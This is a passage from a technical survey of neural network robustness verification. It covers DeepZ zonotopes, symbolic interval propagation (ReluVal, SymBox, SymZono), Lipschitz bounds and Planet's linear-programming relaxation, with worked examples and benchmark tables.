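y₂ − y₁ = 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.5ε_new.

The difference can fall to −0.5, so DeepZ cannot prove that y₂ is at least y₁, although AI2 can. Every other value of the slope λ gives an even lower minimum. AI2's join happens to add no points in this example, whereas DeepZ adds a new source of error at every unstable neuron, even if the zonotope already contains the missing outputs.

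The spurious negative values can also make the approximation less precise in later layers. Suppose the next layer copies the output y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε_new from above and applies another ReLU. The expression ranges over [−0.5, 1], so DeepZ treats the neuron as unstable and approximates again, although interval propagation would show that y is never negative. Jordan and colleagues run interval propagation alongside DeepZ and compute λ and μ from the tighter of the two bounds. In this example, their version passes y through the second ReLU unchanged.

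They also state that their zonotope always lies strictly inside DeepZ's, but the same example contradicts this. Their version leaves the range at [−0.5, 1], while DeepZ's second parallelogram narrows it to about [−0.33, 1]. A verifier can avoid the wider range by intersecting it with the interval bounds again after the ReLU.

### The rule for sigmoid and tanh

AI2 does not support sigmoid or tanh, because neither function divides into affine cases. A parallelogram can enclose their graphs too, but the best slope is less obvious. Both functions are S-shaped. They always increase, are steepest at 0, and flatten as x moves away from 0.

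Singh and colleagues consider only parallelograms that give the output its exact range, from f(l) to f(u). The lower side must therefore pass through (l, f(l)) and the upper side through (u, f(u)). If their slope λ is at most the slope of f everywhere between l and u, then f(x) − λx never decreases on that interval, so the graph of f starts on the lower side, ends on the upper side and stays between them.

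An S-shaped function is least steep at one of the two ends of the interval, so λ can be at most min(f′(l), f′(u)). The parallelogram's height, f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l), shrinks as λ grows, and DeepZ therefore uses the largest permitted slope:

y = λx + μ₁ + μ₂·ε_new, with λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

μ₁ = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ₂ = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)).

(The published formula for μ₂ lacks the outer brackets.)

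For the sigmoid on [−1, 1], f(l) is about 0.269, f(u) is about 0.731, and the slope at both ends is about 0.197. This gives

y ≈ 0.197x + 0.5 + 0.034ε_new.

The half-width of 0.034 is about a seventh of the ReLU's 0.25 on the same interval. For tanh on [−1, 1], the result is y ≈ 0.420x + 0.342ε_new, whose half-width is ten times the sigmoid's. Tanh is steeper than the sigmoid near 0 and flattens considerably by −1 and 1, so its slope at the ends poorly matches the rest of the curve.

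The same problem affects the sigmoid on wider intervals. On [−5, 5], its slope at the ends is less than 0.007, so the parallelogram's sloping sides are almost horizontal. The parallelogram covers 93% of the area of the box that interval propagation would use. On [−1, 1], it covers only 15% of the corresponding box.

Requiring an exact range also makes the parallelogram somewhat less precise. On [−1, 1], a parallelogram whose sides run parallel to the straight line between the graph's two end points has a slope of about 0.231 and a half-width of only 0.007, but it widens the output's range slightly, from [0.269, 0.731] to [0.262, 0.738]. *PaRoT* (2020), which describes a framework for training robust networks, omits this requirement and poses the problem as finding the smallest parallelogram around any activation function's graph.

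Sigmoid and tanh have no straight sections, so a parallelogram that encloses their graphs can have zero height only when l equals u. Each sigmoid or tanh neuron therefore adds a noise symbol, however small ε is. A ReLU adds one only when it is unstable, so DeepZ slows down on ReLU networks as ε grows, while its running time on sigmoid and tanh networks barely changes.

### Comparison with AI2 and Fast-Lin

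Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. The submitted version had used only ten images, and a reviewer had asked for more. According to the software page of the group's laboratory, SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, the percentages leave out images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, so each remaining image counts for slightly more than one percentage point.

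They compared DeepZ with AI2 and with Fast-Lin, a verifier for fully connected ReLU networks. The test used a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units and six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepZ had exactly the same verified robustness as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower than both and proved significantly fewer properties. None of the verifiers ran in parallel because AI2's rules do not parallelise efficiently, as Singh and colleagues explained in their 2019 paper. The test therefore does not measure how much DeepZ gains from running in parallel, which is one of its practical advantages.

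DeepZ agrees with Fast-Lin because both bound each unstable ReLU with the same two sloping lines. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues use the lines y = λx and y = λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l), which are the sloping sides of DeepZ's parallelogram. Jordan and colleagues later proved that the ranges DeepZ computes equal the bounds from an earlier method by Wong and Kolter. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), that method becomes Fast-Lin at this slope.

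One reviewer had already noticed this similarity and wrote that it cast doubt on how new the core idea was. The reviewer credited DeepZ with supporting a wider range of activation functions and giving a guarantee that holds in computer arithmetic, but called the paper a marginal, if interesting, addition. On ReLU networks without convolutions, Fast-Lin can prove everything that DeepZ can. DeepZ's contributions are its speed, its treatment of rounding errors and its support for other kinds of network.

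Singh and colleagues also tried a verifier by Dvijotham and colleagues, which is based on duality in optimisation, but it timed out on every run. This is weak evidence about the method in general because, as the reviewer pointed out, they used only a variant that solves optimisation problems to bound the intermediate layers. Another variant uses interval arithmetic for these bounds and is probably much faster.

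### Results on large ReLU networks

The largest networks in the experiments have tens of thousands of hidden units. ConvBig and ConvSuper are convolutional networks with six hidden layers, and Skip combines the outputs of two convolutional branches. None of them uses max pooling. The table includes one more CIFAR-10 result, at ε = 0.008, from the 2019 paper.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | Verified robustness | Average time |
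|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,544 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 46 s |

(Singh and colleagues list 34,688 hidden units for ConvBig on MNIST, but the layers they describe add up to 48,064, which is also the number on the laboratory's page.)

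DeepZ's clearest result is its speed. AI2 took up to an hour to analyse a CIFAR-10 network with about 53,000 neurons, while DeepZ took well under a minute on average for a somewhat larger network. The comparison is inexact because AI2 ran on different hardware and its network had max pooling layers.

The percentages are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues trained all these networks with DiffAI, a method by Mirman and colleagues that uses abstract interpretation during training to make networks easier to certify. A reviewer of the submitted version noted that such networks were well known to be much easier to verify. The later tests in the 2019 paper include networks trained without DiffAI. On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepZ proved only 46% of the properties at ε = 0.01, which is a tenth of the perturbation it handled on ConvSuper.

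The perturbations on CIFAR-10 are also very small. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, ε = 0.006 can change each colour value by up to about 1.5 levels, compared with about 25 for ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The 50% figure comes from at most 100 images, so its sampling error is about ten percentage points either way.

Another reviewer wanted upper bounds from attacks on the same networks. The laboratory's page now lists results at ε = 0.3 for an MNIST network called ConvBig, with the same size and training method. It classifies 929 of the first 1,000 test images correctly. At most 804 of these are robust, and PRIMA, a later verifier from the same laboratory, certified 775, or 83% of the correctly classified images. DeepZ's 37% comes from only the first 100 images, but the smaller sample can hardly explain such a large gap. The network is probably robust on most of the images that DeepZ failed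 to certify.

DeepZ can lose precision suddenly as ε grows. On a convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 hidden units, also trained with DiffAI, it proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.1 but only 53% at ε = 0.12. DeepPoly, the verifier Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, proved 70% at ε = 0.12, so at least part of the drop comes from DeepZ's approximations.

### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

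Singh and colleagues tested sigmoid and tanh networks, some trained on adversarial examples and others without special training. On the MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons that were trained with strong attacks, DeepZ proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 for both activation functions. On medium-sized convolutional networks at ε = 0.1, it proved 82% with sigmoid but only 33% with tanh. Average running times stayed below 35 seconds.

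On CIFAR-10, the best results were 82% for a fully connected sigmoid network and 46% for a tanh network. The paper's text gives ε as 0.012 for both, but the plots end at 0.0012, which is almost certainly the correct value. The two networks were trained against attacks of different strengths, so it is hard to attribute the gap in results to the activation function.

A reviewer had asked whether the tanh networks were less robust or only harder to verify. DeepZ's results alone cannot answer this, but the 2019 paper answers it for one network by comparing DeepZ with DeepPoly, which gives each neuron an upper and a lower linear bound that do not have to be parallel. On a tanh network trained against attacks, DeepPoly proved 94% of the properties at ε = 0.015, while DeepZ proved 1%. That network was therefore robust on nearly all the images, and DeepZ's enclosure was too loose to prove it. On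 a sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, DeepPoly proved 80% and DeepZ proved 23%.

These two networks have as many units and layers as the ones on which DeepZ had proved 74% a year earlier, and they were also trained adversarially. The difference may come from the strength of the attacks used in training, which the 2019 paper does not give.

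## Symbolic propagation: carrying formulas through the network

AI2 and DeepZ store the dependence between neurons in the shape itself, through shared noise symbols. A verifier can instead use a simple shape, such as a box, and store a separate formula for each neuron. Substituting earlier formulas into later ones loses no precision over any number of affine steps. This is how the first example of interval propagation arrived at z = 2x₁. The only difficulty is handling ReLUs and max pooling.

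### ReluVal's symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier built on this idea. ReluVal keeps a lower-bound and an upper-bound formula for each neuron, both affine functions of the network's inputs. The two formulas start out identical because the first affine step gives every neuron's value exactly, as the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains. In later affine steps, ReluVal builds a neuron's lower formula from the lower formulas of the neuron's inputs with positive weights and the upper formulas of those with negative weights. It does the opposite for the upper formula.

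At a ReLU, ReluVal computes the smallest value of the lower formula and the largest value of the upper formula over the input box. If the smallest value is at least 0, the ReLU is on and both formulas stay unchanged. If the largest value is at most 0, both become 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0. It keeps the upper formula if that formula is never negative over the box, and otherwise replaces it with its largest value, a constant.

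When the final bounds are too loose for a proof, ReluVal divides the input box into smaller boxes and analyses each one separately. The smaller boxes cover the original, so proving the property for each one proves it for the whole region. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists easy parallelisation as an advantage over methods that solve constraints. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than the best verifiers based on SMT solvers, such as Reluplex. SMT solvers are programs that decide logical combinations of arithmetic constraints. However, splitting works best with few inputs. Halving every input's interval once produces 32 boxes for a five-input aircraft collision avoidance network, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

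### One formula per neuron, on top of any domain

Yang and colleagues extended the idea to any abstract domain. They call the combination with boxes SymBox and the one with zonotopes SymZono. Their method replaces ReluVal's pair of bounds with a single formula for the neuron's exact value, and introduces a new variable when no such formula exists.

The verifier stores a shape from the chosen domain, a list of free symbols, and a formula for every neuron that can be written in terms of those symbols. At the start, the free symbols are the network's inputs. For each ReLU neuron, the verifier then performs these steps:

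1. It takes the neuron's affine expression and replaces every earlier neuron that has a formula with that formula, so that only free symbols remain.
2. It uses the domain to compute the bounds l and u of the resulting expression.
3. If l is at least 0, it records the expression as the formula for the neuron's output. If u is at most 0, it records 0.
4. If the neuron is unstable, it introduces a fresh symbol s for the output and records only that s lies in [0, u].

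Yang and colleagues define the last two steps formally through the same splitting and joining that AI2 uses. Their join keeps a formula only if the "on" and "off" branches agree on it. For an unstable neuron they disagree, so the join discards the formula and the output becomes a free symbol. For a stable neuron one branch is empty, and the formula from the other should survive. (The published pseudocode has no special case for an empty branch. Followed literally, it would discard the formula of every active neuron, which contradicts the description in the text.)

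A fresh symbol has the correct lower bound of 0, whereas DeepZ's parallelogram allows negative outputs. But the symbol doesn't show how the output depends on the inputs. Later neurons' formulas can still share it, and it can cancel when those formulas are combined, just as an input can.

Max pooling follows a similar rule. If one value in a block has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all the others, it is always the maximum, and the output takes its formula. For example, in a block with the ranges [0.6, 0.9], [0.1, 0.4], [0, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.3], the first value is always the largest. If the third value's upper bound were 0.7, the bounds would no longer determine which value is largest, and the verifier would introduce a new symbol with the same bounds as in interval propagation, here [0.6, 0.9].

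The formulas and the domain tighten each other. The domain's bounds determine whether a neuron keeps its formula and what range a fresh symbol can take. For each active neuron, the verifier takes the meet of the shape with the equation that sets the neuron equal to its formula. With boxes, this can narrow the neuron's interval to the range of the formula. Narrower intervals let the verifier determine whether more neurons in later layers are active or inactive, so more of them keep formulas.

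### Two worked cases

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron applies a ReLU to 2x + 3y, and the second applies a ReLU to x − y. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's.

In the first case, x ranges over [4, 6] and y over [3, 4]. The expression 2x + 3y then lies in [17, 24] and x − y lies in [0, 3], so both neurons are on and keep their formulas. The output is

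(2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y,

which ranges over [4 + 12, 6 + 16] = [16, 22]. This is exact, because the network is affine on the whole region. Interval propagation subtracts [0, 3] from [17, 24] and obtains [14, 24]. Its lower bound combines the smallest value of the first neuron, which requires x = 4, with the largest value of the second, which requires x = 6.

In the second case, y ranges over [4.5, 5]. Then 2x + 3y lies in [21.5, 27], so the first neuron is still on. But x − y lies in [−1, 1.5], so the second neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces its output with a new symbol s in [0, 1.5]. The network's output becomes 2x + 3y − s, which ranges over [21.5 − 1.5, 27 − 0] = [20, 27].

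Interval propagation gives the same result, so the formulas don't improve the bounds here. The true range is [21.5, 26]. The method's lower bound of 20 comes from x = 4, y = 4.5 and s = 1.5, but the real neuron outputs 0 at those inputs because x − y is negative.

The fresh symbol can still tighten the bounds one layer later. Suppose the next layer computes a = 2x + 3y − s and b = s, and the layer after that adds them. The symbol s cancels and leaves 2x + 3y, with the exact range [21.5, 27]. Interval propagation adds the ranges [20, 27] and [0, 1.5] to get [20, 28.5]. ReluVal gets the same loose range because it has replaced the unstable neuron with the bounds 0 and 1.5, which cannot cancel.

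### Comparing formulas with zonotopes

Theorem 3.7 of the paper compares the methods on perturbation regions that are boxes. It has three parts:

- on fully connected ReLU networks, SymBox is more precise than zonotopes without formulas;
- on the same networks, SymBox and SymZono give the same enclosure;
- for some convolutional networks with max pooling, SymZono is strictly more precise than SymBox.

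The proof of the first part goes through the network neuron by neuron, assuming that SymBox has been at least as precise as the zonotope so far. If SymBox's bounds don't show whether a neuron is on or off, the zonotope's bounds don't either, because they are no tighter. Yang and colleagues assume that each method then gives the output a constant interval from 0 to its own upper bound, and SymBox's upper bound is no larger. If SymBox's bounds do show whether the neuron is on or off, SymBox loses no precision there, while the zonotope may still treat the neuron as unstable and approximate it. "More precise" has to mean "at least as precise" here, because the two enclosures coincide when both methods find every neuron stable.

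The assumption about constant intervals does not hold for every kind of zonotope. A later journal paper, *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), restricts the theorem to the zonotope domain in the Apron library. The theorem does not extend to DeepZ, whose parallelogram bounds the output of the second worked case to [21.2, 26.4], inside SymBox's [20, 27].

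The second part follows because SymBox and SymZono start from the same box and evaluate the same formulas. They therefore compute the same bounds, classify the same neurons as active or inactive, and introduce fresh symbols with the same ranges. Yang and colleagues recommend SymBox for fully connected networks because SymZono takes longer to produce the same results.

For the third part, they take two values that enter a max pooling layer,

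x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂,

where both noise symbols range over [−1, 1]. Each value ranges over [0, 4], so neither is certain to be the maximum, and SymBox introduces a fresh symbol in [0, 4]. But the larger of the two is 2 + ε₁ + |ε₂|, which is never below 1. SymZono splits on which value is larger. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, ε₂ cannot be negative, so x₁ is at least 1, and the other branch is symmetric. The join then has the exact range [1, 4].

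### Output bounds on MNIST networks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with seven fully connected networks and one convolutional network, which has 12,412 neurons and two max pooling layers. The original AI2 program was not available, so they wrote their own version of its transformers and added the formulas to it. They used brightening regions with δ from 0.1 to 0.6, much larger than those in the AI2 experiments, where δ was at most 0.085. At δ = 0.6, every pixel with intensity 0.4 or more can become fully white.

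Yang and colleagues used Planet, an exact verifier that computes tight bounds with linear programming, as a benchmark. The first version of their paper gives each method's bounds on the score for the digit 7, for a single image at δ = 0.6. The table lists the widths of these ranges, where "Zono" means zonotopes without formulas. A network of size 3 × 20 has three hidden layers of 20 neurons.

| Network | Box | Zono | SymBox | SymZono | Planet |
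|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 42.4 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 6 × 20 | 233 | 180 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 × 50 | 78.5 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 × 100 | 93.6 | 52.1 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 × 100 | 2,344 | 1,820 | 752 | 752 | 13.0 |
| 6 × 200 | 7,721 | 5,901 | 2,184 | 2,184 | 233 |
| 9 × 200 | 437,920 | 401,533 | 150,322 | 150,322 | timeout |
| Convolutional | 990 | 373 | 468 | 160 | timeout |

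SymBox and SymZono agree on every fully connected network, as the theorem predicts, and both are much tighter than zonotopes alone. SymBox's range is still 58 times as wide as Planet's on the 6 × 100 network. It is also six times as wide on the 3 × 100 network, although Yang and colleagues describe the symbolic bounds as close to Planet's on every network except the 6 × 100 and 6 × 200. The best range in the table for the deepest network is 150,322, which is too wide to be useful for a proof.

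On the convolutional network, zonotopes alone give a tighter range than SymBox. This does not contradict the theorem, whose first part covers only fully connected networks. SymBox loses precision in max-pooling blocks where no input is certain to be the largest, and zonotopes handle those blocks better. SymZono combines the advantages of both methods and has the tightest range of the methods that finished.

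The published conference paper gives stronger evidence than one output on one image. Yang and colleagues divided the width of each output range by its width under boxes alone, then averaged over three images and six values of δ. On the fully connected networks, SymBox's ranges were between 1.8% and 9.7% as wide as those from boxes, compared with 22% to 42% for zonotopes without formulas. On the convolutional network, the figures were 22% for SymBox, 24% for zonotopes alone and about 8% for SymZono, a slightly different order from the single-image result. Whether SymBox or zonotopes alone give narrower ranges on a network with max pooling therefore seems to depend on the image and on δ.

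They also ran the smallest network on 1,000 randomly chosen test images:

| δ | Zono | SymBox | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 55.7% | 20.0% | 9.0% |

The percentages are again relative to the width from boxes alone. At δ = 0.1 the three methods differ little. As δ grows, zonotopes lose most of their advantage over boxes, while SymBox keeps a larger share of its advantage.

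The conference paper also compares formulas with the powersets of AI2. With up to 32 zonotopes at once, the better of two zonotope libraries produced ranges 8% to 23% as wide as those of boxes on the six smaller fully connected networks, and it timed out on the largest. SymBox produced narrower ranges on all of them. The powersets also needed about 32 times as much time and memory as a single zonotope, so on these networks formulas improved precision more and took less time and memory.

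### Neurons decided and properties proved

SymBox's precision depends on how many neurons it can prove stable, because only stable neurons keep their formulas. For another image, Yang and colleagues counted the ReLUs that each method could prove stable. The three numbers in each table cell are for δ = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Network (neurons) | Box | Zono | SymBox | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 (60) | 57, 44, 34 | 59, 52, 38 | 59, 53, 44 | 59, 56, 55 |
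| 6 × 100 (600) | 289, 160, 106 | 513, 200, 125 | 589, 510, 236 | 593, 558, 493 |
| 6 × 200 (1,200) | 472, 247, 181 | 782, 339, 195 | 1,176, 790, 250 | 1,189, 1,089, 772 |
| 9 × 200 (1,800) | 469, 271, 177 | 770, 350, 200 | 1,773, 741, 263 | timeout |

SymZono decided the same number of neurons as SymBox on each of these networks. On the largest one, SymBox decided 98.5% of the neurons at δ = 0.1, while zonotopes alone decided 43%. At δ = 0.6, SymBox decided only 15%. Judging by Planet's results on the 6 × 200 network, much of this drop seems to come from the method. At least 772 of that network's neurons really are stable at δ = 0.6, but SymBox recognised only 250. Once many neurons in the early layers have fresh symbols, the bounds in later layers become so wide that almost no neurons there look stable.

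The convolutional network has a much larger share of stable neurons. Even boxes decided 11,280 of the 12,412 neurons at δ = 0.6. SymBox decided 11,659, slightly fewer than zonotopes alone (11,786), and SymZono decided 11,877.

For a third image, Yang and colleagues recorded the largest of the six values of δ at which each method could prove robustness, together with a time in seconds:

| Network | Box | Zono | SymBox | SymZono | Planet |
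|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 0.2 (11 s) | 0.5 (13 s) | 0.6 (13 s) | 0.6 (17 s) | 0.6 (20 s) |
| 6 × 20 | none (13 s) | 0.2 (17 s) | 0.5 (15 s) | 0.5 (22 s) | 0.6 (36 s) |
| 3 × 50 | 0.2 (13 s) | 0.3 (19 s) | 0.6 (19 s) | 0.6 (28 s) | 0.6 (76 s) |
| 3 × 100 | 0.1 (16 s) | 0.3 (29 s) | 0.6 (38 s) | 0.6 (56 s) | 0.6 (351 s) |
| 6 × 100 | none (29 s) | 0.2 (81 s) | 0.4 (90 s) | 0.4 (154 s) | 0.6 (1,297 s) |
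| 6 × 200 | none (63 s) | 0.1 (399 s) | 0.3 (323 s) | 0.3 (651 s) | 0.3 (15,823 s) |
| 9 × 200 | none (112 s) | none (1,674 s) | 0.3 (643 s) | 0.3 (1,525 s) | timeout |
| Convolutional | none (2,341 s) | 0.2 (6,718 s) | 0.2 (5,125 s) | 0.3 (8,585 s) | timeout |

SymBox proved robustness at larger values of δ than zonotopes alone on every fully connected network, and it was also faster on the two largest. It matched Planet's δ on four of the six networks that Planet finished, usually in a small fraction of the time. It had no such advantage on the convolutional network, where only SymZono reached δ = 0.3.

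These times probably cover all six values of δ together, since some exceed the limit of one hour per run stated in the first version of the paper. Planet's 15,823 seconds on the 6 × 200 network would then average about 44 minutes per run. The conference paper raises the limit to eight hours for convolutional networks, but the 6 × 200 network is fully connected. The longest times in the conference paper also fit this reading, because they exceed 24 hours in total but average less than five hours per run.

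The conference paper adds a convolutional network with 89,572 neurons and no max pooling. A machine with 16 GB ran out of memory when analyzing it with zonotopes, with or without formulas. SymBox finished and proved robustness at δ = 0.3 for the one image tested, with output ranges about 1% as wide as those of boxes. The listed time was about 29 hours.

### Helping an exact verifier

The bounds on hidden neurons also help exact verifiers. For example, if SymBox proves that a ReLU is always on, Reluplex can treat it as an affine step and skip the case where it is off. In exact arithmetic, this removes only cases that cannot occur, so the combined verifier remains sound and complete.

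Yang and colleagues tried this on one of the aircraft collision avoidance networks, with five input points and five perturbation sizes per point. Computing the SymBox bounds took less than a second per query.

| Input point | Reluplex alone | Reluplex with SymBox bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 879 s | 368 s |
| 2 | 8,451 s | 412 s |
| 3 | 1,615 s | 115 s |
| 4 | 1,831 s | 483 s |
| 5 | 20,216 s | 3,698 s |
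| Total | 32,992 s | 5,076 s |

The total running time fell from more than nine hours to less than an hour and a half, a factor of 6.5. Two hard queries account for about two thirds of the time saved. Using the bounds cut one from 14,301 seconds to 2,002 and the other from 6,513 to 141. The first version of the paper mentions one query that became slower, from 39 to 45 seconds, and the conference paper adds another, from 5 to 7 seconds. The runs with and without the bounds gave opposite verdicts on one further query, possibly because of rounding errors.

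### Comparison with Lipschitz bounds

The journal version compares symbolic propagation with a method based on Lipschitz constants. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a Euclidean distance d moves the vector of scores by at most L·d. A large margin at the original image therefore guarantees that the label stays the same within some radius. Yang and colleagues computed L with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, and searched for the largest L∞ radius that symbolic propagation could certify on the same images.

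| Network | Image | Lipschitz radius | Symbolic radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.037 |
| 3 × 20 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 3 × 20 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.031 |
| 9 × 200 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.007 |
| 9 × 200 | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| 9 × 200 | 3 | 0.0024 | 0.008 |

Symbolic propagation certified a larger radius than the Lipschitz method every time, and one about three times as large on the deeper network. The real difference may be greater, because the manuscript's formula overestimates the Lipschitz radius. For n pixels, an L∞ ball of radius r contains points at a Euclidean distance of r√n from its center, and the margin can change by up to √2 times the Euclidean distance the scores move. The certified radius should therefore be the margin divided by L√(2n). With m labels, the manuscript's formula gives a radius √(m/2) times as large, or about 2.2 times for ten digits. If the radii in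 the table come from that formula, the Lipschitz values should be less than half as large.

The Lipschitz method has the advantage of using one constant for every image. Computing the constant took about ten minutes for the 9 × 200 network, after which each new image needs only a forward pass and a few arithmetic operations. On six small sigmoid and tanh networks, Yang and colleagues checked 10,000 images at twenty radii in less than a minute per network, including computing the constant. They suggest using the Lipschitz method to certify the easy images quickly and a more precise method for the rest.

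They also used abstract interpretation to bound each neuron's slope near a particular image, which gives a smaller constant that is valid only there. On the same six networks, this reduced the constant by less than 1% and took about five times as long.

The journal paper ranks DeepPoly above both of its zonotope libraries in precision, but its experiments include neither DeepPoly nor DeepZ.

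## Linear programming: searching for the worst case

AI2, DeepZ and symbolic propagation all work through a network one layer at a time. A verifier can instead write down constraints for all the layers together and have a solver find the smallest margin that satisfies them.

### From a network to a linear program

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. For example, minimising 2a + 3b subject to a + b ≥ 1, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 gives 2, at a = 1 and b = 0. Some algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time. The older simplex algorithm is often faster in practice despite its exponential worst-case running time, as Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

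For certification, the program has one variable for each input and two for each neuron, namely its value before and after the activation function. Three kinds of constraint connect them:

- each input lies in its interval;
- each layer's values before activation equal Wx + b, where x is the previous layer's output;
- each activation's output equals the function applied to its input.

Only the activations are nonlinear. The verifier replaces each with a relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that every point on the activation function's graph satisfies. The linear program's objective is the margin against one rival label.

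Every real run of the network satisfies all these constraints, so the program's minimum can't be higher than the true smallest margin. A positive minimum therefore proves that the rival class never gets the highest score, but a negative minimum is inconclusive, as with any enclosure.

This formulation represents the affine steps exactly. In the first interval propagation example, where z = y₁ + y₂ wrongly seemed to reach −1, the linear program gives the true range of [0, 2] because x₂ must have the same value in both equations.

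### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable ReLU with input x, output y and bounds l and u, the tightest relaxation consists of three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together, these inequalities describe the triangle that a zonotope cannot represent. It has the same upper side as DeepZ's parallelogram but two lower sides instead of one, and a linear program can include the second lower side by adding one inequality.

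The second worked case for symbolic propagation shows the benefit. Call the inputs x₁, in [4, 6], and x₂, in [4.5, 5]. The output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − h, where h is the ReLU of x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1.5], the triangle is

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x₁ − x₂, h ≤ 0.6(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The output decreases as h increases. Because h ≥ x₁ − x₂, the output is at most x₁ + 4x₂, which is at most 26. The upper side of the triangle limits how large h can be, so the output is at least 1.4x₁ + 3.6x₂ − 0.6, which is at least 21.2.

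| Method | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation and SymBox | [20, 27] |
| DeepZ | [21.2, 26.4] |
| Linear program with triangles | [21.2, 26] |
| True range | [21.5, 26] |

The upper bound is now exact. The lower bound is the same as DeepZ's because it depends only on the side the two shapes share.

Ehlers also gives a relaxation for max pooling. If a block has inputs c₁, …, cₖ with lower bounds l₁, …, lₖ, its output d satisfies d ≥ cᵢ for every i and

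d ≤ c₁ + … + cₖ − (l₁ + … + lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ).

He describes these as the tightest possible linear constraints, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* states that they are not optimal. The two claims are compatible because Ehlers uses only the lower bounds of the inputs. For the earlier pair 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and 2 + ε₁ − ε₂, each with the range [0, 4], the constraints give the correct minimum of 1 for the larger value but allow a maximum of 6. Adding d ≤ 4, which follows from the upper bounds, gives the exact range.

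### Planet: bounds first, then cases

The triangle depends on l and u, so a verifier needs bounds on every neuron before it can build the linear program. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, starts with interval propagation. It then builds the program and solves it twice for each neuron, once to minimise the neuron's value and once to maximise it. The new bounds narrow the triangles, which tightens the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the total change falls below a threshold.

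Planet also adds the violation of the property to these programs as a constraint, for example that a rival's score is at least as high as the label's. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that violate the property. That is enough, because the property holds if no such input exists.

The relaxation alone would make Planet incomplete. Ehlers therefore combines it with a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a list of clauses. The search works as follows:

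1. The SAT solver selects a state for one neuron: on or off for a ReLU, or the position of the largest input for a pooling block.
2. Planet propagates bounds through the network to find other neurons whose states follow from this choice.
3. A linear programming solver checks whether the constraints still have a solution, with exact equations for the neurons whose states are settled and relaxations for the rest.
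4. If they have none, Planet adds a clause that forbids this combination of states, and the SAT solver backtracks.
5. If every neuron has a state and the constraints have a solution, the solution is a real input that violates the property. If the SAT solver runs out of combinations, the property holds.

Short clauses rule out more combinations, so Planet searches for a small set of states that conflict. It gives each settled neuron a slack variable, which measures how far the solution breaks that neuron's constraints, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then repeatedly forces the largest slack to zero and solves again until no solution remains. The neurons whose slacks it forced to zero are enough to cause the conflict.

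Planet also learns clauses from linear programs that have solutions. In a network without max pooling, it minimises the sum of the outputs of all the ReLUs whose states are still undecided. If this minimum is positive, these ReLUs cannot all be off, so Planet adds a clause requiring at least one of them to be on.

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) confirms that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's. It also criticises Planet for having no heuristic to decide which neurons to split first, and for not searching for a violating input, which could end a run early. Ehlers's algorithm uses the SAT solver's general-purpose heuristics to choose the next neuron.

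Ehlers's experiments suggest that the relaxation matters more than the rest of the search. He trained a small network to predict collisions between two vehicles and generated 500 queries about it. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, and Yices, an SMT solver, were too slow to be practical on their own. When he added the relaxation's constraints to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries.

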